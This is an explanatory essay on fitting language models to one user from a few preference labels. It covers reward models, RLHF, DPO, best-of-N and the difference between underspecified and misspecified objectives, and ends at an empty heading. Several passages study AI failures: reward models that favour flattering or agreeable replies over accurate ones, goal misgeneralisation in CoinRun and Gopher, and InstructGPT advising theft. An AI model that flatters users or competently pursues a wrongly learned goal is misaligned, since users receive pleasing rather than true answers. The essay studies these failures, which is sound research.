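# Fitting a model to one user from a few labelled preferences, and the risks of underspecified objectives

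## What does it take to fit a model to one person?

Personalising a language model means changing its answers to suit one user. Chatbot companies already adjust their models to human preferences, but mostly to those of people in general. After a first round of training on text, they ask many people which of two answers is better, then train the model to write the kind of answer they prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Fitting a model to one person uses the same kind of data and many of the same methods, but with far less data. A company can buy hundreds of thousands of judgements from a crowd, while a single user will give perhaps a few dozen before losing patience.

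### From choices to scores

The data are labelled comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which one the user preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the label does not show which of these qualities mattered.

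A reward model turns such marks into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people will like that response. Engineers usually build it from a pretrained language model by removing the last layer, which predicts words, and fitting a layer that outputs a single score. Nobody ever observes the "true" score of an answer, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

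P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The formula also allows for inconsistent choices. If a person's true score for A is 1.5 higher than for B, they will still pick B about one time in five, so a single label can favor the answer they like less.

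### From scores to responses

A reward model writes nothing. The model that writes is the policy, and there are three common ways to steer it with preference data.

The first is reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can push the policy into strange text that happens to score well, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, set out among their preliminaries:

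new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

For the two responses above, if the starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, the new policy writes A 53% of the time with β = 1. With a weaker penalty, the same moderate difference in scores raises that figure to 83% (β = 0.5) or 99% (β = 0.25).

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula shows that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. The constant drops out because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. In the example with β = 1, A's probability changed by a factor of 2.64 and B's by a factor of 0.59, and the logarithm of 2.64/0.59 is 1.5, the original difference in scores. The probability of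 each recorded choice can therefore be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and the policy can be trained directly on the comparisons.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy writes A one time in five, eight draws have an 83% chance of including at least one A, so best-of-8 has about the same effect here as reinforcement learning with β = 0.5. Each reply then takes as much computing as generating eight responses. This method is attractive for personalisation because a system can serve a thousand users with one policy and a thousand scoring rules, without retraining between users.

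### Why everyone's labels fail the individual

All of this depends on whose scores the reward model has learned, and in ordinary RLHF it learns a blend of many people's. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which one group of users likes detailed answers, another likes concise ones, and their labels are pooled. If the groups are the same size and hold their preferences equally strongly, detailed answers win half the comparisons. The best-fitting difference in scores is then zero, and collecting more labels from the same mix of users doesn't change that. The reward model therefore rates the two styles as equally good, even though every user prefers one of them.

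The pooled model also fits poorly when the groups differ in size. Suppose 70% of users prefer detail and 30% prefer brevity, each with a score difference of 3, so that everyone picks their own favourite 95% of the time. Detailed answers then win 68% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.76, a mild preference for detail that matches neither group. Its prediction misses the majority's true rate by 27 percentage points and the minority's by 63. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller group always has the larger error, and that this error grows as the majority grows. They describe the pooled reward model as majority voting, but the score tracks the share of the vote and leads to majority rule only once a policy maximises it.

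In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves every user unhappy about half the time. A model can do better only if it knows who is asking before it chooses an answer.

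*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of the problem in terms of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but is not given to the reward model as input. The labeller's identity is the obvious case, since developers usually combine labels anonymously. The paper's hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, then including it is worth an average of +1.2 units per student, but it loses four out of five comparisons and gets the lower score.

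Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory equal to the average probability that an answer beats the other answers on offer. The pooled score therefore reflects how often people prefer an answer but largely leaves out how much they care, so it does not measure average benefit.

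The researchers also show the effect in real data. A well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic contains some comparisons that people labelled for helpfulness and others that they labelled for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on the mixture, without including labels for the criterion used. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The harmlessness model scored the harmful response higher in 4% of cases, the helpfulness model in 52%, and the mixed model in 25%. Here the hidden context is the labelling criterion rather than the person, but training combines the conflicting preferences in the same way.

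Pooling is sometimes justified. The same paper proves that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people disagree only through random slips that affect all answers alike. Li and colleagues accept the assumption that users have the same preferences on matters such as factual accuracy and safety. Whether pooling is suitable therefore depends largely on how much real users differ, and the evidence on that is mixed.

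In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, the system from chess, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They read the second figure as a sign that the typical user's preferences bear almost no relation to the crowd's, which seems too strong. These users supplied an average of only 59 queries each, spread over some twenty models, and the two standard methods gave very different results from the same votes, so much of the apparent disagreement with the crowd is probably noise.

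*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers firmer evidence from the ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants. Participants showed stable differences in how much they rewarded length. The average effect was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between individuals. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in eleven marks longer answers down. But it was hard to learn from a short record how any one person differed. With a median of six conversations per person, the most useful kind of personal information improved the prediction of new choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants improved it by 1.11.

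### Many users, then one new one

Most research on this problem uses the set-up described in *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025). The developer starts with labelled comparisons from many users, each tagged to show which comparisons came from the same person. The tag need not identify anyone. The developer uses these data to train a personalised reward model, whose scores depend on the user as well as on the prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the score of A for that user replaces r(A).

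Then a new person, who contributed nothing to the training data, labels a few comparisons. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) call these the adaptation set. In their paper, *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, the adaptation set has 16 labels, while the training set has more than 300,000. The system must then either predict which of two unseen responses the person will prefer or write responses the person will like. Researchers check the predictions against choices they held back. To write responses, the system can use any of the three ways of steering a policy.

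*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a setting that looks more like a product. Students come to a tutoring chatbot one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the chatbot shows two answers in different teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof and a worked example, and records which one the student chooses. It starts with no data and uses earlier students' choices to serve later students better. As in much of this literature, the students are simulated. A second language model plays each one from a written profile.

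Predicting a new user's choices is harder than predicting further choices by people in the training data. Barreto and colleagues separate the two problems, and their analysis shows why the number of raters matters so much for new users. They bound the gap between a reward model's error in training and its error on the whole population. In this bound, more labels from the same raters reduce the gap only to a fixed level, while more raters shrink it towards zero. For a fixed budget, the bound therefore favours collecting a few labels from each of many people, though a system that must learn to adapt also needs to see several choices by the same person.

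### Instructions, memories and choices

Most people today encounter personalisation through the system prompt, rather than through any of the methods above. Deployed systems typically insert information about the user into this block of text, which the model receives before the conversation (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). The information includes instructions the user wrote and a list of memories, which are facts stored from earlier conversations. In the example prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the list comes with a direction to use whichever memories are relevant and not to force in the rest.

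A user can read, correct and delete a preference written as text, and one sentence can convey a fact, such as a nut allergy, that no reasonable number of comparisons would reveal. But somebody has to put the preference into words. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour. Barreto and colleagues argue that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one answer to another, and that choices between pairs reveal their criteria indirectly.

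Before their conversations, participants in the PRISM study rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues found that response length, which the survey never mentioned, was the feature most strongly linked to participants' later ratings. People's relative priorities among the listed qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. However, participants who had asked for shorter answers in written comments on earlier conversations did give length less weight. What people write can therefore reveal their preferences about something as concrete as length, but the abstract priorities that a settings page tends to ask for did not predict this preference.

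Some preferences may be hard to put into words, even with care. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared two ways of predicting which stories, jokes, patches of code or academic papers people reward. One scored each text against the best written criteria and automatic checks the researchers could find. The other added a model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts. The written criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These are shared preferences, learned from very large numbers of verdicts, and the analysis treats individual taste as noise. The result supports the idea that people's choices can reveal preferences they could not write down, but it does not show that twenty choices by one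 person would reveal much about those preferences.

People can make the same choice for different reasons. In the earlier question about the South African president, the user who preferred the Ramaphosa answer may care about accuracy, like fuller replies, or appreciate the advice to check. A one-line written instruction would have made the reason clear. A few labels usually fit several such explanations equally well, which leaves the objective underspecified.

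## How does an underspecified objective differ from a misspecified one?

An objective is underspecified when several reward functions fit the available data equally well. The true one may be among them, but the data do not show which it is. An objective is misspecified when the system learned it under assumptions that exclude the true reward function, so more data of the same kind will not correct it. With either fault, a system can predict a user's recorded choices well and still give answers the user dislikes, but the remedies differ.

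### Five choices

Suppose a new user labels five comparisons and each time prefers the reply that is both shorter and more in agreement with what the user already thinks. The system scores replies with two weights, w_b for brevity and w_a for agreement. In every pair, the preferred reply is one unit higher on both features, so its score is higher by w_b + w_a.

With weights (2, 0) the user cares only about brevity, with (0, 2) only about agreement, and with (1, 1) about both equally. The difference in scores is 2 in each case, so under all three weightings the Bradley-Terry formula gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.881, and all five together 0.881^5, or about 0.53. Another fifty pairs of the same kind would not help distinguish the three. Only the sum of the weights affects the fit, so (3, −1), which describes a user who loves brevity and somewhat dislikes being agreed with, fits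 equally well.

The accounts make different predictions when each reply has only one of the two features. Given a short reply that contradicts the user and a long one that agrees, weights of (2, 0) on brevity and agreement predict that the user will choose the short reply 88% of the time, compared with 12% for (0, 2) and 50% for (1, 1). This objective is underspecified, and one comparison of this kind would do more to determine the weights than fifty in which the same reply has both features.

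Now suppose the user cares about neither brevity nor agreement and instead picks the more accurate reply, a feature the system cannot represent. Say the user picks the accurate reply 88% of the time, and in 80% of pairs it is also the shorter, more agreeable one. The user then picks the shorter, more agreeable reply in 73% of comparisons, and the fitted sum of the weights settles near 0.99. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.32 after 50 comparisons to about 0.03 after 5,000, so more data increases the system's confidence in the false conclusion that the user likes brevity, agreement or some mixture. Given a short, agreeable, false answer and a long, critical, true one, the system predicts that the user will pick the false answer 73% of the time, when the user would actually pick it 12% of the time.

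This objective is misspecified, but an ordinary test would not reveal it. On fresh pairs collected in the same way, the user does pick the shorter, more agreeable reply 73% of the time, so the system looks calibrated.

### The formal version

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe both faults in one framework. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour, but their definitions apply equally to comparisons. They assume the person has a true reward function, R*. A data source is a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate, usually in unlimited quantity. The learner receives f(R*) and selects some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = f(R*).

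If f returns the same data for two reward functions, no learner can tell them apart from that data alone. Grouping all possible reward functions by the data f returns for them gives the invariance partition of f. The learner can find the right group but has no evidence about which member is correct. In the example, f turns the weights into the probability of choosing the shorter, more agreeable reply, and each group is a line along which w_b + w_a is constant.

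The ambiguity is harmless if every member of a group leads to the same h, where h is whatever the system computes from the learned reward, such as the best reply to a prompt. When one candidate reply is both the shortest and the most agreeable, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all rank it first, so the system does not need to identify which of them is right. But when the only short reply contradicts the user, the three lead to different choices.

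Skalse and Abate describe misspecification as a case where one function, g, produces the data but the learner assumes another, f. The learner then finds a reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. Skalse and Abate call f robust to this mistake if every R_H the learner could find this way is equivalent to R* for the purpose at hand, for instance because both rank all policies in the same order. They also require that f be good enough when its assumptions hold, and that g never produce data that would be impossible under f. A second version of the definition replaces equivalence with a distance between reward functions and requires the error to stay below some ε.

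### What comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out these groups for comparison data. In their setting, a task has many steps that each earn some reward, and the person compares sequences of steps by their total reward. If the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve, and the learner sees unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of fragments, including single steps and empty sequences, the data determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of only complete sequences determine less, because reward can move between earlier and later steps without affecting the comparisons, as long as the total of every complete sequence changes by the same amount.

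Similarly, if each of a chatbot's replies gets one score, the same constant can be added to every score for a given prompt without changing which reply is best.

A less expected result is that a person who always picks the better option gives the learner less information than one who sometimes slips, provided that the slips follow the assumed curve. The frequency of slips shows how far apart two options are, while perfectly consistent choices show only their order. The order is not enough to choose between approaches when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a user ranks a good answer above an adequate one, and both above a useless one. If these are worth 3, 1 and 0, an approach that yields a good or a useless answer with equal chance is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than the adequate answer. If they are worth 1.5, 1 and 0, the same approach is worth 0.75 on average, which is worse. Perfectly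 consistent comparisons of the three answers fit both sets of values.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in most data sources, except error-free comparisons, is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Comparisons between gambles would remove the harmful ambiguity that error-free comparisons leave, since they fix the relative sizes of differences in value.

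The condition "the same environment" is important. The researchers prove that if actions lead to different outcomes in use than they did during learning, a reward function that fits the original data perfectly can assign any value to the affected actions. This result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Still, a system that learns from comparisons of single replies and then carries out long tasks for the user faces roughly this kind of change in environment.

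These theorems also assume unlimited data, and most assume that the data include every relevant pair. A user's adaptation set is limited and leaves out some relevant pairs, so in practice underspecification has three sources.

An objective can be underspecified because there are too few labels. If a user makes five choices in the same direction, those choices have a probability of 0.21 when the sum of the weights is 1 and 0.91 when it is 4. That is weak evidence for the larger value. Fifty more choices of the same kind would distinguish the two, because about 37 would be expected to go in that direction if the sum is 1 and about 49 if it is 4.

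An objective can also be underspecified because the labels never separate two features, such as brevity and agreement. More labels of the same kind don't help, so the user has to see pairs that separate the two features.

The last is ambiguity that remains after unlimited comparisons of every available pair, such as a constant added to all scores, or the size of the differences when the user never makes a mistake. Researchers use the term "partial identifiability" for ambiguity that unlimited data of a given kind cannot remove. The tie between brevity and agreement is therefore also a case of partial identifiability if the only pairs one can collect are those in which the two features vary together. A different kind of evidence can help. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two data sources are ambiguous in different ways and neither is strictly more informative, combining them always leaves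 less ambiguity than either has alone. A sentence from the user asking for short answers would be such a source.

### How the assumptions can be wrong

Misspecification can begin with a missing feature, like accuracy in the example. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about reward functions that omit some of the features that matter. Under certain assumptions, optimising such a function can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad by the true standard.

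Even when the features are right, the model of how people choose may be wrong. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied how much of this error a learner can tolerate when it infers preferences from a person's actions. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley-Terry curve to many options, still ranks all policies correctly if its only error is in how noisy it assumes the person is. Any other error can make the ranking wrong. To find just the best policy, the learner only needs the person to have some chance of taking any action and to take the best ones most often. A learner that assumes the person behaves perfectly can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

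None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards than earlier ones) or a wrong account of where actions lead. These proofs count any error as failure, however small. But the 2024 paper measures the size of the error, and it finds that even mild mistakes about either can make the inferred reward very wrong.

The result about noise is only partly reassuring for personalisation. Misjudging a user's consistency multiplies every score by a constant, which does not change the ranking of replies or any best-of-N choice. But the outcome of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the scores. Doubling them has the same effect as halving β, which raised the share of response A from 53% to 83% in the previous section's example.

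A system can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping stands out, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

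The researchers simulated such errors in small grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among those open to them, and a robot inferred the person's goals while assuming a different list of paths. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes, and the median loss in every class was zero because the mistake was too small to change the robot's behaviour. Some errors also cancel out. When the best path was on both lists and one list contained the other, the average loss was 0.04 if the robot assumed too few options and -0.04 (a gain) if it assumed too many. They prove that this kind of error is neutral on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

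The high-loss class combined two errors: the best path was on the robot's list but not open to the person, and the person had options that the robot did not know about. The average loss in this class was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In one case the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava had been available, and inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options, which makes this class of error less likely.

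A system can be wrong about what a user was choosing between even in a labelled comparison, where it knows exactly which two replies it showed. A user who read only the first paragraph of a long reply, for example, did not compare the two full replies on record. A product also makes the robot's mistake if it treats a user's acceptance of one reply as a preference for it over everything else the model could have written.

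People also choose things as steps towards something else. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a policy that Christiano and colleagues trained on people's comparisons of clips from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The standard model counts only the reward earned within each clip, so it treated reaching the top of the ladder as valuable in itself. As a result, the policy climbed the ladder and stayed at the top.

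Van Roy gives a small example in which a little of this confusion is enough to cause failure. A worker must pass through an unpleasant step, with a reward of −1, to reach a large but rarely available reward M. If the learned reward for the unpleasant step is M/20, and the large reward is rare enough, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay on that step forever, receiving −1 each time, which is the worst possible result. A tutoring chatbot could fail in the same way if a student preferred replies that opened with a clarifying question, because good answers followed, and the chatbot learned to keep asking questions. To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy propose adding to each clip's total reward an estimate of how promising its final position is, and learning both the reward and the estimate from the choices.

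The remaining source of misspecification lies in what the labels measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable a reply really is, s is some other feature that the labels happen to reward, and α is the share of the reward that tracks the real thing. Take α = 0.6, with invented values for two replies. One has q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, for a score of 0.62. The other has q = 0.7 and s = 0.9, for a score of 0.78, so a policy that maximises r picks the less acceptable reply. The paper constructs a case in which tuning lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers although the reward looked predictive in training. Flattery is an obvious candidate for s. The model of choice may be faultless in such a case. The label correctly records what the user preferred at that moment, which may differ from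 what the user wants from the system.

### Where the words come from

Misspecification is an old term in statistics for a model whose assumptions do not match the process that produced the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) popularised the current use of "underspecification" in machine learning. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, just as a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. In real use these predictors can behave quite differently, even when they differ only in the random starting point of training. The 2022 journal version reports examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics, among other fields. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification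 with structural failure, in which the predictor that does best on the training domain is the wrong one. Structural failure is close to what this section calls misspecification.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term "underspecification" to goals. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained on correct feedback behaves well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. The paper attributes this to underspecified feedback and contrasts it with specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong.

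One of their experiments closely resembles fitting a model to a handful of examples. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the unknown values before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" It did this even though the prompt also contained a written instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. The ten samples were equally consistent with asking only for the values it needed and with always asking a question first.

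In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It did this less often when they had placed the coin at random in some training levels.

Underspecification is a property of the data. It can lead to goal misgeneralisation, a failure that occurs when training selects the wrong candidate objective and the model later meets situations where that objective and the right one call for different behaviour. The candidates need not fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short games in which monsters were nearly always present. It learned to collect protective shields, and valuing them was good enough in training even though shields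 never earned any reward and apples did. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

The definition also requires the system to remain competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this matters. A better model of the world makes a system less clumsy, but if the reward is biased, it can also help the system plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal. Likewise, a stronger policy would be better at giving agreeable answers to someone who only wanted short ones.

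Researchers distinguish the two terms in different ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that goal misspecification is often due to under-specification, which makes one a cause of the other. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) calls a feature underspecified when a human teacher paid it too little attention, as when a person shows a robot how to carry coffee without watching how close the cup comes to people. The robot assumes that the demonstrations reflect everything the teacher cares about, so it can become confident but wrong about what the teacher wants. By the definitions used here, the robot's assumption is a case of misspecification, because it is a wrong model of how people behave.

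### Why the two faults run together

Even with fixed definitions, it can be hard to tell whether a failure came from an underspecified objective or a misspecified one. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful questions, so that "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" fitted the labels equally well. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the advice on theft, in which case the labels were wrong. Shah and colleagues, who discuss this case, leave the question open.

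*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post, argues that many failures have several causes at once and that using a single label hides this. The CoinRun failure, for example, could have come from levels that were too similar, a reward that ignored speed, or an algorithm that settled too early on one strategy. A commenter objected that a list of causes doesn't help much in planning a solution, because it doesn't break the problem into parts that would solve the whole problem if each were solved.

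When a system has only a few labels from one person, an underspecified objective can have the same effect as a misspecified one for a more basic reason. The system has to act even when the labels fit more than one objective, so it often chooses using a prior, meaning a belief about likely preferences formed before the user's labels arrive. Suppose the system has learned from earlier users that nine in ten people with this pattern of choices care about brevity, and one in ten about agreement. The five comparisons fit both, so the odds stay at nine to one and the system assumes the user cares about brevity. That is wrong for one user in ten, and fifty more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error, just as if the objective had been misspecified.

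Other data could correct an underspecified objective but not a misspecified one. If this user twice chose a long, agreeable reply over a short, critical one, the odds would shift to about six to one that the user prefers agreement. If the prior gave that preference zero probability, no number of such choices could raise it.

Priors still help. Skalse and Abate point out in the 2023 paper that a learner needs to be reliable only within a set of likely rewards, if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the learner prefers its members. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the judgement about which rewards are likely. Shah and colleagues consider keeping every candidate that fits the data and deferring to a person when the candidates disagree. They note that requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious to be useful, and that averaging over the candidates brings back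 the dependence on a prior.

### What each fault calls for

When an objective is underspecified, the system needs evidence to distinguish the remaining candidates only if they recommend different replies. Until it has that evidence, it can ask the user or choose a reply that is acceptable under every candidate. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas with a genie who checks before granting the golden touch: "are you really sure? even food?"

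To correct a misspecified objective, the developer has to change its assumptions by adding a feature, using a better model of choice, or asking a question that gets closer to what the user wants, but cannot expect to remove every error. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that labels directly reflect the underlying reward, apart from random noise. Since any such assumption about human psychology will be somewhat wrong, he argues for trusting only methods that tolerate moderate errors.

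Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that inferring from the same data both what a person wants and how they choose always admits degenerate solutions if the learner just favours the simplest joint explanation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, a user who likes agreement and picks what they like produces the same choices as one who dislikes agreement and reliably picks what they dislike.

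New comparisons can help distinguish the two faults if brevity, agreement and accuracy vary independently across the pairs shown. Some pair of weights will predict the new choices well if the user was choosing based on brevity or agreement, but none will beat guessing if the user was choosing based on accuracy, which the model has no feature for. With only a dozen labels, however, a user who follows a missing feature is hard to distinguish from one who answers carelessly.

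Merker and colleagues' method deliberately replaces a robot's confident mistake with uncertainty. It estimates which features the teacher neglected, discards the robot's beliefs about those features, and keeps what the robot learned about the rest. The robot then asks the teacher to compare options that differ on exactly the neglected features. The method needs a list of features that already includes everything that matters, so it would not help the user who was choosing on accuracy.

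## How much can a handful of choices reveal about a person?

A labelled comparison is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so N comparisons have at most 2^N possible sets of answers. A system that relies only on these answers can therefore distinguish at most 32 users after five comparisons, 32,768 after fifteen, and about a billion after thirty. It reaches these limits only if every question splits the remaining users in half. The five comparisons in the previous section fell far short of this, because people who like brevity and people who like agreement would mostly give the same answers to all five.

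Suppose the system has 100 candidate reward functions, all equally likely. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information. Identifying the right candidate takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits, so seven perfect answers could be enough.

Real people slip. If an answer reflects the user's real preference with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.75 this comes to about 0.19 bits, so picking one of the 100 candidates takes at least about 35 answers. The minimum is 13 if answers are right 90% of the time, and about 100 if they are right 65% of the time. All these figures assume ideal questions and independent errors, so a real system would need more.

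A model can serve a user well without identifying that user's exact preferences. In a simulation by Barreto and colleagues, each user either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, so there were 8,192 possible users. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of them, but a model that had learned from other users correctly predicted about 70% of a new user's later choices after ten answers. Unlike real users, the simulated ones never made mistakes when answering.

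### How noisy is a label?

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues) cites two earlier evaluations in which pairs of annotators agreed on the better reply only about 65% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, found average agreement of 67% across eleven types of task.

Two people who want the same thing agree when both answer truly and also when both slip, so their agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)², not p. Setting this to 0.65 gives p = 0.77. But agreement would also be 65% if nobody ever slipped and a typical question split people 77 to 23. In the first case there is nothing to personalise, because everyone has the same preferences, whereas in the second each label accurately records what that person prefers.

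*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal if it comes from people's own beliefs and experience. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement is signal. In two datasets where several people judged each pair of replies, they found that more than 75% of disagreements involved things such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. But they classified the disagreements by reading the pairs. Someone without strong views might choose differently on different days between two equally good replies that differ in length, so some of these disagreements may still be noise.

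Asking the same person again is a better test of whether disagreement reflects taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 judgements after three days and picked the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If their preferences stayed the same and their slips were independent, a label matches the real preference about 80% of the time. With so few repeats, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 88%. The study also counted a second answer of "about the same" as a mismatch, so outright reversals may have been rarer than 32%. Still, these people agreed with themselves hardly more often than strangers agree with each other in the other studies. The tasks differed, so one rate can't be subtracted from the other, but the result is a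 reason not to assume that most disagreement is taste.

The calculation also assumes that there is a fixed preference behind every label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that there often isn't one. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same question months apart. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Errors that favour neither side average out over many labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that pushed in one direction. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

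Estimates for whole datasets also can't be checked against known correct labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset described earlier, at 39%, but acknowledges that what counts as noise is ambiguous when judgements are subjective. It also notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so no single error rate fits every pair.

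Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label reveals more about which reply the user prefers when the difference between the replies' scores is larger. A difference of 1.1 corresponds to 75% accuracy. At a difference of 3, or 95% accuracy, a label carries up to 0.72 bits of information about the preference. At a difference of 0.5 it carries 0.04 bits, so it would take more than sixteen of these labels to match one at a difference of 3. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves more generally that the guaranteed accuracy of a learned reward rises with the size of the true score differences and with how well the comparisons link the replies to one another.

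### Why a few labels can be enough

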